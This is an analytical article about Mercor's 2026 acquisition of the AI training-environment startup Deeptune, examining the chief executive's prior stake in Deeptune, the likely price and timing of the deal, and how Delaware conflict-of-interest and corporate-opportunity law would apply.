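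In September, Mercor published a training run that outsiders can examine more closely. It released the trained model and the training program, but not the training tasks. Mercor used 1,928 tasks to train the larger of the two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues had used. The model made 16 attempts at each task, or about 31,000 per pass through the data. None of the training worlds or prompts appear in the APEX-Agents benchmark. The model's score on the full benchmark rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

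These results are better evidence that the tasks Mercor's experts write are useful for training than that application copies like Deeptune's are. Of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, 422 ask only for a written reply. The February model ran its own code in 98% of its attempts, up from 19% before training. In September, Mercor moved its trained models to an agent program with no application tools, where they could only run code and work on files, and most of the improvement remained. An agent that can answer a legal question by searching PDFs with a short program has little use for a copy of a word processor, but it would still need the copy of Salesforce to correct the customer's address, because the record exists only inside the application.

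## The investment in March 2026 and the purchase in July

Deeptune announced its $43 million Series A on 19 March 2026. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Lazarus also named the venture firms 776, Abstract Ventures and Inspired Capital as investors. 776, also written Seven Seven Six, already knew Deeptune well from when the startup worked on dubbing.

Nobody involved publicly discussed selling the company. Lupo told Lazarus that realistic copies of workplaces would become "the core focus of data in general". He told recruits that Deeptune was probably the only early-stage company in New York where they could work on frontier AI. According to SiliconANGLE, he planned to use the money to expand his staff of 20. In a statement reprinted in *Deeptune: $43 Million Raised For AI Simulation Platform In Series A Funding* (Chowdhry, 2026), Lupo wrote of "distilling the entire economy into environments",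 which sounds like many years of work.

In covering the round, Lazarus and SiliconANGLE both cited an estimate that the reinforcement learning market would grow from $11.6 billion in 2025 to more than $90 billion by 2034. That estimate covers all reinforcement learning tools, so it is a poor guide to what labs would spend on environments that imitate software such as Slack. Anthropic's reported discussions about spending $1 billion on environments in a year are more relevant to Deeptune's business.

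Mercor announced the purchase on 9 July, 112 days after the funding announcement. Lazarus and The Next Web both called this three months, and SiliconANGLE, more accurately, called it nearly four. Startups often announce a round weeks after the investors have signed, so Foody may have invested in February or earlier.

Venture firms usually expect to hold a stake for years, so this was a quick exit for Andreessen Horowitz. Deeptune probably did not need money when it sold. If its 20 or so employees cost $500,000 a year each, including benefits and office space, it would have spent about $3 million on them in 112 days. Its computing bills are unknown, but most of the $43 million was probably still in the bank. Deeptune's owners did not have to accept an offer, so Mercor's must have been attractive.

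### Foody among the angel investors

Foody's investment in Deeptune became public in March, when Lazarus named him in an article and SiliconANGLE repeated his name the same day, although Lazarus wrote in July that he had "quietly" helped fund the company. The public learned only in July that he had hoped to buy it.

Foody's name would not have stood out in March, because startups like to have angel investors from their own industry who can give advice and introduce customers. Noam Brown of OpenAI, which buys environments, and Yash Patil, whose company already did business with Mercor, also fitted that pattern.

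Foody may also have invested before the Series A. In the July announcement, he called himself "an early investor", which could refer to an older stake, but nobody has reported one. SPEEDA Edge did not list him among Deeptune's backers in 2023, and he is unlikely to have been an unnamed one, because he says he met Lupo only in about July 2024. He could still have invested without an announcement in the 20 months or so between that meeting and the Series A. More likely he meant the Series A itself, since investors often call any round up to about that stage "early". An older stake would matter because he would probably have paid less for the shares and made more on the sale.

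### Two explanations on the same day

Foody explained his investment twice on 9 July. He told Lazarus that buying Deeptune was "in a lot of ways the main motivation". In the announcement on Mercor's site, he said he had invested because he admired Lupo and Deeptune's technical ambition, and that combining the companies felt obvious for the same reasons. He wrote that he and Lupo had met "long before we started talking about working together".

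Both explanations can be true, since people who want to buy a company generally admire it, but they give different impressions of when Foody decided to buy Deeptune. Someone who read only the announcement would assume that he had backed a founder he liked and thought of a purchase later. In the interview, he described the investment as a step towards the purchase.

The interview is probably closer to the truth than the announcement. Foody's answer could raise awkward questions about his stake, so he had little reason to invent it. The announcement is marketing copy, and it describes Deeptune as "a small, focused team of engineers and operators", the words Lupo had used in March. But a chief executive who has just bought a company may like to think he planned it all along, and Foody hedged his answer with "in a lot of ways".

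If Foody was already considering a purchase, his timing was odd. Mercor could probably have bought Deeptune for less before Andreessen Horowitz invested, because a large funding round usually raises a company's valuation. Perhaps Lupo did not want to sell yet, or Mercor was not ready to bid. An angel investment also normally buys too few shares to sway a vote, so it gives a potential buyer little power. It does help the investor get to know the founder and hear how the company is doing, which Lazarus called "a front-row seat".

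It is unclear whether Lupo or Andreessen Horowitz knew what Foody intended when they let him into the round. They may have welcomed a possible buyer among the shareholders, or they may have unknowingly given a future bidder information they would otherwise have guarded more carefully.

### Mercor as a Deeptune customer

Mercor was also a Deeptune customer. Foody disclosed this in the July announcement, as evidence that Mercor had seen the quality of Deeptune's work "firsthand". He did not say when Mercor started buying from Deeptune, what it bought or how much it spent. In her July article, Lazarus reported Foody's stake in Deeptune but did not mention that Deeptune was a Mercor supplier.

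For a time, then, Mercor was probably paying a company that its chief executive partly owned. If Mercor was already a customer when Foody invested in March, the overlap lasted at least until July. If Mercor became a customer later, it chose a supplier in which he already had a stake.

The orders may have mattered much more to Deeptune than to Mercor. If Mercor bought ten high-quality application copies at $300,000 each, the price one of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for a complex program, it would spend $3 million. That is at most 0.5% of The Next Web's estimate of Mercor's annual net revenue, but it would roughly cover Deeptune's staff costs, as estimated above, for the whole period between the two announcements. Large orders can also raise a startup's sale price, because buyers often judge a young company by its revenue. Mercor's spending could therefore have made Deeptune more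 expensive to buy, though nobody has reported that it did.

### The terms and a rough estimate of the price

The terms the companies disclosed mostly concern staff. Lupo and his entire team were to join Mercor in New York. Mercor was newer to the city than Deeptune, although Lazarus's wording could suggest that the team was moving there. Mercor opened its New York office in 2026, as Foody wrote in November.

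Fenwick, Deeptune's law firm, listed 18 people who worked on the sale, nearly one for every Deeptune employee. They included specialists in tax, privacy, antitrust and executive pay. Pay specialists usually work out what happens to employees' share options and whether staff get bonuses for staying. The length of the list is weak evidence of the price, since large firms often credit everyone who worked on a deal.

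Still, the March round allows a rough estimate of the price. Investors in a Series A commonly receive between 10% and 25% of the company. At those percentages, the $43 million would have valued Deeptune at between $172 million and $430 million, including the new money. The investors had little reason to accept less four months later, since most of the cash was probably unspent and Mercor was eager to buy. Mercor therefore probably paid at least $170 million and perhaps several hundred million. This estimate assumes that Deeptune's round was typical, which it may not have been.

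A price in that range would have been a lot for Mercor to pay entirely in cash. It had raised $350 million in its October 2025 round and had other uses for the money. Mercor may well have paid partly in its own shares, in which case the two sides would have had to agree on what the shares were worth. According to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg, Mercor was telling investors that it had at least one term sheet, a preliminary written offer, at a $20 billion valuation. Deeptune's owners would have wanted to use the old $10 billion valuation and Mercor the new one, because $200 million in shares would have been about 2% of Mercor at the old valuation but only 1% at the new one.

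Anyone who accepted Mercor shares was also exposed to the company's problems. In March, the same month as Deeptune's funding round, hackers got into Mercor's systems through malware planted in LiteLLM, an open-source programming library. The hacking group Lapsus$ later claimed to have four terabytes of the company's data. Contractors sued, and The Next Web reports that Meta, then a big customer, paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Mercor said in June that the breach had affected only a very limited subset of sensitive information.

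Any Deeptune employees who received Mercor shares may have had an early chance to sell some, because the funding round Mercor announced in November included an offer to buy shares from employees. It is unclear whether former Deeptune staff could take part. Riley notes that Mercor has not said how much of the $750 million went to employees.

### Signing and closing

Foody's "will acquire" and the press's "acquired" may refer to different stages of the same deal. In an acquisition, the two sides first sign a contract, and the buyer pays and takes ownership at closing, which can come weeks or months later. In small private deals, signing and closing often happen on the same day.

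None of the July press reports gave a closing date or cited a document that would establish one, and The Next Web used both "is buying" and "has bought" in the same article. Mercor knew better than any reporter whether it owned Deeptune yet, so its use of the future tense is some evidence that the deal had not closed. But Foody ended the announcement by welcoming Deeptune to Mercor, so he may not have chosen the tense carefully.

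Antitrust law may explain this. US law requires companies to notify the government of most purchases above a threshold of roughly $130 million in 2026, and generally to wait 30 days before closing. If the price estimate above is about right, Mercor's purchase was large enough to qualify. In that case, the companies may have signed shortly before the announcement and closed in August or later, which would fit Foody's wording. Or they may have signed by early June and closed by 9 July, which would fit the press reports. In the second case, Mercor would have signed less than three months after Foody's investment was announced.

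Fenwick's use of antitrust lawyers fits either timetable. It also fits a smaller deal, since someone still has to check whether the rule applies. In November Riley dated the purchase to July, but he linked to SiliconANGLE's 9 July article, so his report does not independently confirm the closing date.

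## The conflict-of-interest question and who could have lost

On 10 July, the day after Mercor's announcement, The Next Web published an article that was mostly about Mercor's valuation. It also said that public reporting had not established whether Mercor's board or outside investors reviewed Foody's personal stake in Deeptune before the deal closed. It called this "the question a $20bn price tag asks the board to answer first", but did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing or claim that there had been no review.

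The article appeared one day after the announcement and does not mention any attempt to ask Mercor, so what it leaves out is weak evidence of anything. If the deal had not yet closed, the directors could still have reviewed the chief executive's stake after the article came out.

Lazarus, who interviewed Foody for Fortune, presented his "front-row seat" at Deeptune as a shrewd move: "Call it relationship-building or call it a strategic hold." She did not mention Mercor's board. Her account would worry Deeptune's owners, whereas The Next Web's question concerns Mercor's.

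As of early December 2026, Mercor, its directors and its investors do not appear to have publicly answered the conflict-of-interest question. In his November post, Foody explained why Mercor had bought Deeptune but did not mention his own investment. Riley did not raise the subject in his report on the new funding, and Fenwick named Deeptune's lawyers but not the people who approved the sale.

The investors in that round may have got an answer in private, since companies raising $750 million normally have to tell new investors about deals with insiders. Nvidia, Salesforce and the others invested four months after The Next Web's article. Perhaps they were satisfied or did not much care, since a $50 million overpayment for Deeptune would have been only 0.25% of the $20 billion valuation.

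### Mercor's other shareholders

If Mercor paid more than Deeptune was worth to it, every Mercor shareholder lost in proportion to their holding. In October 2025, Forbes estimated that each of the three founders held roughly 22%, in an article that Pakistan Link reposted. The day after the Deeptune announcement, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026), in Forbes México, reported that each founder would be worth $4.3 billion if Mercor completed a round at $20 billion, which implies a 21.5% stake. By November the estimate was 21%. *Indian American Mercor founders see fortunes double to $4.2 billion* (Ramesh, 2026) gives that figure for Hiremath and Midha, and *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives it for all three founders. Mercor declined to comment on Forbes's estimates of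 the founders' wealth.

On these figures, Foody's co-founders, Hiremath and Midha, together own about 42% of Mercor, and investors and employees own about 37%. Apart from Foody, the two co-founders probably had the most to lose from a high price. If Mercor paid $250 million for a company worth $200 million to it, each would have lost $10.5 million.

Hiremath and Midha were also in a good position to object. Midha chaired the board, and Hiremath, if he was already co-chief executive, could have led the negotiations in Foody's place. Nobody has reported that either of them invested in Deeptune. If neither did, they had the same interest in the price as the other shareholders, which gave those shareholders some protection. But the three co-founders have been friends since high school, and Hiremath and Midha may not have wanted to question Foody over a sum that was small compared with their own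 fortunes.

Showing that Mercor overpaid would require evidence from the time of the deal, such as an independent valuation or a rival bid well below Mercor's price. A later failure of Deeptune's products would not be enough, because sensible purchases also go wrong. The doubling of Mercor's valuation does not show that the price was fair either, because shareholders might have gained slightly more if Mercor had paid less.

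### Would Foody have gained from a high price?

If Foody owned 0.5% of Deeptune, which is probably a generous assumption, his stake would have cost about $0.9 million to $2.2 million, a large cheque for an angel investor. This assumes that the March round valued Deeptune at $172 million to $430 million, the range estimated earlier from typical Series A terms.

If Mercor paid in cash, each extra dollar on the price would have brought Foody half a cent as a Deeptune shareholder. It would also have taken a dollar out of Mercor, costing him 21 cents as the owner of 21% of the company:

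change in Foody's wealth per extra dollar = $0.005 − $0.21 = −$0.205

If Mercor had overpaid by $50 million, he would have gained $250,000 and lost $10.5 million. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger stake.

| Assumed stake in Deeptune | Cost of the stake in March | Gain per extra dollar paid | Loss as a Mercor owner | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $86,000 to $215,000 | 0.05 cents | 21 cents | −20.95 cents |
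| 0.5% | $0.86 million to $2.15 million | 0.5 cents | 21 cents | −20.5 cents |
| 5% | $8.6 million to $21.5 million | 5 cents | 21 cents | −16 cents |

Foody would have profited from Mercor overpaying only if he owned a larger percentage of Deeptune than of Mercor. That is very unlikely, because all the Series A investors together probably bought no more than 25% of Deeptune, and Andreessen Horowitz, as the lead, presumably took much of that.

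Foody can't easily sell shares in a private company, so a dollar of Mercor shares may have been worth less to him than a dollar of cash. But with a 0.5% stake in Deeptune, he would have gained from Mercor overpaying only if he valued a dollar of its shares at less than 2.4 cents.

Mercor was also a Deeptune customer, and unnecessary orders could have raised Deeptune's value. If buyers valued a startup like Deeptune at 20 times its annual revenue, each extra dollar a year in orders from Mercor would add $20 to Deeptune's value. Foody's share of that would be 10 cents, less than the 21 cents he would lose through Mercor. He would come out ahead only if the valuation exceeded 42 times revenue and somebody other than Mercor bought Deeptune. If Mercor bought it, Mercor would pay the inflated price, and Foody would bear 21% of the increase. Since he says he invested with such a purchase in mind,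 he had little reason to inflate Deeptune's revenue.

### Profit, choice of target and payment in shares

Foody may have made money on the investment even if Mercor paid a fair price. Say he bought his 0.5% for $1 million in March, when Deeptune was worth $200 million, and Mercor paid $300 million in July. His shares would have brought him $1.5 million, a profit of $500,000 in less than four months.

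A $500,000 profit would give him only a weak reason to prefer a deal to no deal, because his 21% share of the loss would exceed that profit if the purchase left Mercor worse off by more than about $2.4 million. The profit could therefore have swayed a close decision, but it would not have made a seriously bad purchase worthwhile for him.

The profit could also have been Mercor's. If Mercor had invested the $1 million in March, it would already have owned 0.5% of Deeptune and paid $1.5 million less in July. Foody would have received 21% of the $500,000 gain through his Mercor shares, and the other shareholders would have received the remaining $395,000. That is very little money for a company of Mercor's size, but the other shareholders could reasonably object to a chief executive personally taking an investment in the company's own line of business. The objection would be much stronger if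 Lupo had offered the investment to Mercor, or had let Foody in only because he ran Mercor. Mercor would have lost nothing if its directors had turned the investment down, or if Lupo had refused to take money from a customer.

Foody's stake may also have affected which company Mercor bought. In January, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 sellers of environments, and Deeptune is the only one Foody is reported to have invested in. On the figures above, a $500,000 profit would have swayed him only if the best alternative was worth at most $2.4 million more to Mercor than Deeptune.

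Foody's familiarity with Deeptune is a bigger worry than the money. He already knew Lupo and the company well, so he could easily have settled on it without looking hard at its competitors. That mistake could cost Mercor tens of millions of dollars even if everyone acted honestly. Mercor's internal records should show whether it compared Deeptune with other suppliers or asked any of them for a price, but neither Mercor nor the press has said whether it did.

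If Mercor paid in shares, the amounts change but Foody's incentive is still in the same direction. For a $200 million purchase, pricing Mercor's shares at the old $10 billion valuation instead of the new $20 billion one would have given Deeptune's owners an extra 1% of Mercor, worth $200 million in November. If Foody owned 0.5% of Deeptune, he would have gained $1 million of this and lost about $42 million because his share of Mercor would have been smaller.

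Paying in shares makes the price harder to judge, because anyone checking whether the deal was fair would have had to value both companies. SiliconANGLE noted that the purchase came during a fundraising push, so Mercor's value was changing while the two sides negotiated. Foody knew more about the fundraising than Deeptune's other owners did, and perhaps more than some of Mercor's.

### Deeptune's other shareholders

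Foody had no reason to overpay, and by the same calculation he had a good reason to underpay. With a 0.5% stake, he gained 20.5 cents for every dollar Mercor saved. The other sellers therefore had more cause for concern than Mercor's shareholders did. They included Lupo, Andreessen Horowitz, the other venture firms and angels, and any employees who held shares or options.

Some of Deeptune's existing owners may have lost money in March. If Foody already expected Mercor to pay $300 million for the company, he bought shares at a $200 million valuation knowing something that the existing owners may not have known. His $500,000 profit came out of what they would otherwise have received, but they may have lost far more on the rest of the round, because they could have asked every investor for a higher price had they known that a wealthy buyer was interested. The round's $43 million bought 21.5%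 of Deeptune at the $200 million valuation, but would have bought 14.3% at $300 million. The difference would have been worth about $21.5 million in July, and nearly all of it would have gone to other investors, who may have known nothing of Foody's plans.

This example probably makes Foody's knowledge sound too definite. He may have hoped to buy Deeptune someday without knowing what Mercor would pay for it, and he may have told Lupo what he had in mind. Messages from before the March round would help settle this, especially any in which Foody discussed a likely price with colleagues at Mercor but not with Lupo.

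The other danger was that Foody would use what he learned as an investor to make a low bid in July. Small investors usually receive less information than the lead investor, but even an occasional update can reveal how fast a startup is spending money or whether other buyers are interested. Mercor could already judge the product as a customer, so it would have gained more from details like these than from information about the product. Evidence that Foody passed confidential information to Mercor's negotiators, who used it to lower the price, would show harm. So would evidence of a higher offer that Deeptune's owners never got to consider.

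Deeptune's owners had some protection. The company had its own law firm, and probably enough cash to turn down a poor offer. Foody was on its list of shareholders, so the people negotiating the sale must have known he had a stake. Andreessen Horowitz had invested far more in Deeptune than he had and has a lot of experience selling startups, so it had the motive and the skill to resist a low price.

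The employees were probably in a weaker position. Startup employees tend to hold few shares or options and see little of the negotiations, so they have to rely on the founder to get a good price. Lupo was about to join Mercor, so he had to bargain with his future boss. In deals like this, the buyer often offers the founder and key staff generous pay to stay, which can leave less money for the shares. Nobody has reported what Mercor offered Lupo or his team.

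### The case for Foody

Foody has not publicly defended the arrangement, but there is good evidence that he did not conceal his stake. Lazarus listed him among Deeptune's investors in March, and Foody mentioned the investment himself when he announced the purchase. Mercor's directors could therefore hardly have missed the stake, and they could have asked him about it.

But the March article gave only Foody's name and job, not how much he had invested or that Mercor might buy Deeptune. Mercor's shareholders would have been better protected if directors with no stake in Deeptune had learned both of those things, and had then decided without Foody whether to buy the company and how much to pay.

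His wealth is another defence. A $500,000 profit is about 0.02% of the $2.2 billion that Forbes estimated he was worth before the November round, equivalent to $23 for someone with $100,000. It is hard to believe he would risk his reputation, or a much larger loss on his Mercor shares, for so little. However, the size of his stake is unknown, and most of his fortune is in shares that he can't easily sell.

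If the money really was trivial to him, he could also have cheaply removed most of the conflict by selling his stake to Mercor for what he paid or by giving up the profit. He may have done so, but neither he nor Mercor has said that he did.

The last defence is that the investment helped Mercor by building a relationship with Lupo. A founder who is ready to sell may go first to an investor he trusts. Lupo may also have preferred Foody's money to Mercor's, because other customers might have been uneasy about a supplier partly owned by a data company that sold to the same labs. In that case, Foody took a risk with his own money, and Mercor got most of the benefit.

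How much the investment added is unclear, since Mercor could also get to know Lupo as a customer. If it did put Mercor first in line to buy Deeptune, Mercor's shareholders benefited partly at the expense of Deeptune's, because a buyer that reaches a founder before anyone else may not have to outbid other buyers.

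## What law and investor agreements require when a chief executive has a stake in the target

The duties that directors and executives owe a company's shareholders depend mainly on the state where the company is incorporated, which may not be where it has its offices. Mercor's help page for contractors lists its legal name, Mercor.io Corporation, and its San Francisco address, but no state of incorporation, and press coverage of the purchase gives none for either company. Both are probably Delaware corporations, because venture investors usually prefer Delaware and lawyers write the standard startup contracts for companies incorporated there. California, the most likely alternative, is somewhat stricter. There, approval by the other directors protects a deal in which a director has a stake only if the deal was also just and reasonable for the company.

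Foody owed duties of loyalty and care to Mercor. He probably owed none to Deeptune, because a small shareholder who holds no office in a company is generally free to act in his own interest. Delaware law therefore gives Deeptune's other shareholders little protection from him. They had to rely on Deeptune's directors and on the general rule against lying to someone to buy their shares.

### Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law

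Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers deals between a company and any business in which one of its directors or officers owns shares. It sets no minimum holding, so it covered Mercor's purchase of Deeptune however small Foody's stake was. A court cannot cancel such a deal, or make a director or officer pay damages because of the personal interest, if disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approved it, or if it was fair to the company and its shareholders.

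This protection dates from March 2025. Before then, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, the same kinds of approval kept a deal from being void merely because an insider had an interest in it, but did not protect anyone from liability.

Approval by directors gives legal protection only if all of them, or all members of the committee that decides, know the material facts about the executive's interest, the deal and the executive's part in starting or negotiating it. A majority of the disinterested directors must then vote in favour, in good faith and without gross negligence. The executive may take part in the negotiations without losing the protection if the directors know about it.

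Mercor's board almost certainly voted on the purchase in some form. Few boards would leave a deal of $170 million or more to management, and if Mercor paid in new shares, the board had to authorise them. The important question is what the directors knew when they voted. A careful lawyer would have wanted the minutes to record the size of Foody's stake, what he would receive for it and his hope in March that Mercor would buy Deeptune.

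It is less clear which directors could vote. A director is disinterested if he is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. Hiremath and Midha have been Foody's friends since high school, and Delaware judges consider friendship when assessing a director's independence. In a 2015 case about two oil companies run by the Sanchez family, the state's Supreme Court held that a 50-year friendship, combined with business ties, was enough to cast doubt on a director's independence at the start of a lawsuit.

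Suppose Mercor's board consists of its three founders and two investors. If Foody is the only director with a conflict, three of the other four must vote for the deal. If friendship also disqualifies Hiremath and Midha, most of the board has a conflict, and a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. Only the two investors could serve on that committee.

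If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume that the director is disinterested, and a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. Mercor is private, so its directors would not get this presumption.

If Mercor's shareholders had voted on the purchase without Foody, Hiremath and Midha could have approved it by themselves, unless their ties to Foody disqualified them. Their combined 42% of Mercor would have been 53% of the votes left after excluding Foody's 21%, if every share carries one vote. Nobody has reported such a vote, and a buyer's shareholders don't normally get one.

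If neither approval was valid, the people who made the deal would normally have to prove that it was fair. Delaware courts would examine both the price and how the two sides reached it.

### Was Foody's interest material?

The Delaware Code defines a material interest as an actual or potential benefit that the company's shareholders do not generally share. For a director, the benefit must also be one that "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director’s judgment". For anyone else, it must be material to that person. Foody presumably sits on Mercor's board, so the test for directors would apply to him.

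The $500,000 profit in the earlier example of a 0.5% stake would hardly have affected his judgment. A 5% stake could more plausibly have done so, since at a price of $300 million it would have brought him $15 million, possibly in cash.

The legal form of the purchase matters too, because a director who is a party to a deal is not disinterested, however little he gains. If Mercor bought the shares directly from each Deeptune shareholder, Foody was a party. If Deeptune merged with a Mercor subsidiary, a common way to buy a startup with many small shareholders, the companies were the parties and Foody only received payment. Neither company has disclosed which method they used.

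If Foody was not a party to the purchase and his interest was immaterial, the purchase was probably an ordinary business decision legally. Courts generally leave such decisions to the board. *The Delaware Way*, from the State of Delaware, describes this policy as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. A shareholder who sued only because they thought Mercor had paid too much would lose.

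The rules are stricter for controlling shareholders. A controlling shareholder must have a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power that amounts to control. Foody's 21% stake alone is not enough, but many startups give founders' shares extra votes, so his voting power may be greater. The three founders, who together own about 63%, would also count as a control group if they had an agreement or understanding to act together. Founding a company together is not in itself such an agreement.

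If Foody did belong to a control group, approval by the full board would not protect the purchase. Either a committee with the power to negotiate and reject the deal would have had to approve it, or the deal's terms would have had to make it conditional on a vote of disinterested shareholders. If neither condition was met, the purchase would have had to be fair.

### How the courts have treated the 2025 amendment

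The amendment was legally secure by the time Mercor bought Deeptune. A shareholder of Clearway Energy had challenged it in a dispute over an asset that the company bought from its majority owner in April 2024. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a committee of independent directors had approved the purchase, but the shareholders had not voted on it. Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* reports that the shareholder alleged that the chief executive and the majority owner had caused the company to overpay. A Mercor shareholder would be most likely to make the same kind of complaint.

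The shareholder argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, and had wiped out existing claims. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear such cases and that the amendment only changes when that court may grant a remedy. Other Delaware statutes already limited remedies in similar ways, for example by letting companies shield directors from damages for carelessness.

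The protection still depends on how the board behaves. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) describes a ruling of 26 August 2026 about Whole Earth Brands, a listed company bought by an investment firm that the chief executive's father controlled. The complaint alleged that the chief executive had leaked confidential information to his father's firm and refused to promise to stop, and that the board knew this and still let him see papers about the sale. The judge held that the board's conduct could amount to gross negligence, which would forfeit the protection. She let the claims against the chief executive and the executive chairman go ahead but dismissed those against the five outside directors.

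Whole Earth's chief executive ran the company being sold, while Foody ran the buyer, so the danger at Mercor would have been that Foody might tell Lupo how much Mercor was willing to pay. Foody had little reason to, but a careful board would still have kept its top price from him or put someone else in charge of the talks.

### SolarCity and NetSuite

Elon Musk and Larry Ellison had far larger conflicts when their companies bought businesses they partly owned. In 2016 Tesla, where Musk was chief executive, bought the solar-panel installer SolarCity. Musk was SolarCity's chairman, and two of his cousins had founded the company and ran it. The same year Oracle, where Ellison was a co-founder and executive chairman, bought the business-software maker NetSuite. Shareholders of Tesla and Oracle sued, saying their companies had paid too much.

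| | Tesla and SolarCity | Oracle and NetSuite | Mercor and Deeptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's share of the buyer | about 22% | about 28% | about 21% |
| Executive's share of the target | about 22% | about 39% | unknown (0.5% assumed) |
| Executive's net gain per extra dollar paid | about zero | about 11 cents | −20.5 cents |
| Price | about $2.6 billion in shares when agreed | $9.3 billion in cash | undisclosed |
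| Who decided for the buyer | the board, without a special committee | a committee of independent directors | undisclosed |
| Outcome in court | the deal was fair (upheld in 2023) | an ordinary business decision (upheld in 2025) | no reported lawsuit |

The third row applies the same arithmetic to all three executives. By that calculation, only Ellison stood to gain if his company overpaid, but it leaves out other motives. SolarCity was running short of cash, and its collapse would have hurt Musk's reputation, his cousins and SpaceX, another Musk company that had lent SolarCity money.

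Musk proposed buying SolarCity to Tesla's board several times before it agreed, and he spoke to the bankers advising Tesla on the deal. But he stayed out of some board meetings and the final vote. The bankers found SolarCity's cash problems, so Tesla lowered its offer. About 85% of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders then favoured the deal. The trial judge found that Musk had been too involved but that the price was fair, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in June 2023, almost seven years after the first lawsuit.

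Oracle was more careful when it bought NetSuite. Ellison withdrew from the discussions, and the board gave a committee of independent directors the power to negotiate, look at alternatives or walk away. The committee first offered $100 a share and eventually agreed to $109. NetSuite's largest outside shareholder, the fund manager T. Rowe Price, thought this too low. Outside shareholders tendered only about 53% of their shares, just over the half that the deal required. The trial judge found that Ellison did not control Oracle and had not interfered with the committee, so nobody had to prove that the price was fair.

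These cases apply only partly to Deeptune. Courts decided both under the older law, and both executives owned enough of the target for the price to matter greatly to them. If Foody's stake was as small as an angel investor's usually is, a court might never consider whether the price was fair. Musk and Ellison also ran listed companies, which had to publish the price and the executives' holdings, so shareholders knew what to sue over.

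The lesson about procedure does apply to Mercor. Musk had to defend the price at a trial that he might have avoided with a committee like Oracle's. A committee of two investors with their own adviser would have cost Mercor very little compared with the price of Deeptune. The law probably didn't require one, but it would have given Mercor an easy answer to The Next Web.

### Did the March investment belong to Mercor?

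Proper approval of the acquisition in July might not settle a complaint about Foody's purchase of Deeptune shares in March. Section 144 covers deals that involve the company, and Mercor was not a party to that purchase. Delaware judges apply a separate rule, the corporate opportunity rule, when an executive personally takes a business opportunity that should have gone to the company.

The leading case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, a chain of sweet shops that sold a lot of Coca-Cola and wanted a cheaper supplier. In 1931 he personally acquired an interest in the bankrupt Pepsi-Cola business, then used Loft's money, staff and premises to build it up, with Loft as the main customer. The Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to Loft.

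*Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996) shows the limits of the rule against directors taking their company's business opportunities. Robert Broz owned a mobile-phone company and sat on the board of another, Cellular Information Systems (CIS). A broker offered him a mobile-phone licence for part of Michigan, and he bought it for his own company. CIS had recently emerged from bankruptcy and was selling licences, and its chief executive and some of its directors had told Broz that CIS was not interested in the Michigan licence. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Broz, although he had never formally presented the offer to CIS's board. It added that presenting an opportunity to the board gives a director a kind of safe harbour from later claims that he took it improperly.

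When an executive takes a business opportunity for himself, judges consider whether the company could afford it, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it or reasonably expected to get it, and whether taking it put him in conflict with his duties. They weigh these factors together, and no single one is decisive.

Mercor could have afforded an angel investment, having raised $350 million five months earlier. It built environments itself and bought from Deeptune, so Deeptune was close to its business. Foody's remark that he invested largely with an acquisition in mind is the best evidence for the other two points, because an executive who buys into a company expecting his employer to want it has recognised his employer's interest and put himself on both sides of the later deal.

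Foody's defenders could reply that the opportunity in March was to buy a small, passive stake, and that Mercor supplies data rather than investing in startups. Mercor had no contract or option to buy Deeptune, and Lupo might have turned Mercor down as an investor. They could add that Mercor got the opportunity that mattered, the chance to buy the whole company, whereas Guth kept Pepsi for himself.

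Even a passive stake can give shareholders grounds to sue. In a 2004 case, eBay's shareholders complained that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had allocated eBay's executives shares in other companies' initial public offerings, which were almost sure to rise in price. The executives argued that eBay was not an investment company. The judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because eBay held hundreds of millions of dollars in securities. Goldman was also eBay's banker, so the shares looked like a reward for eBay's business. If Deeptune let Foody invest because Mercor was a valuable customer, a Mercor shareholder could likewise argue that his stake was a reward for Mercor's business.

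On the known facts, the claim is arguable but not strong, and it would not be worth much money. The usual remedy is to hand over the profit, which would be $500,000 in the example of a 0.5% stake. The claim could be stronger if evidence showed that Foody used confidential Mercor plans to decide on the investment, or that Mercor was already preparing a bid in March.

Mercor could also have waived its claim. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company give up specified opportunities, or whole categories of them, in its certificate of incorporation or by a decision of its board. The standard waiver for startups probably would not help Foody, though, because it excludes the company's employees. It appears in the model contracts of the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, which many startup lawyers use as a starting point. It covers investors and outside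 directors, who often back several companies in the same field. Foody would have needed a waiver of his own, which Mercor's board could have granted quickly if he had asked.

### What venture investors demand by contract

Minority investors in a startup rely on negotiated terms as well as the courts. The NVCA's model certificate of incorporation gives holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors buy, a veto over some major decisions, such as selling the company or creating a new class of shares. Its model investors' rights agreement lists other actions that need board approval, including the votes of one or more directors chosen by the investors. The list includes deals with the company's own directors, officers and employees.

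Such a clause would probably have covered the money Mercor paid Foody for his Deeptune shares, but it might not have covered Mercor's earlier orders from Deeptune. The model extends the rule to an insider's "associates", which include a company only if the insider runs it or owns at least 10% of a class of its shares. If the Series A shares count as a class of their own, Foody could have reached 10% by investing about $4.3 million, which would be a very large angel investment.

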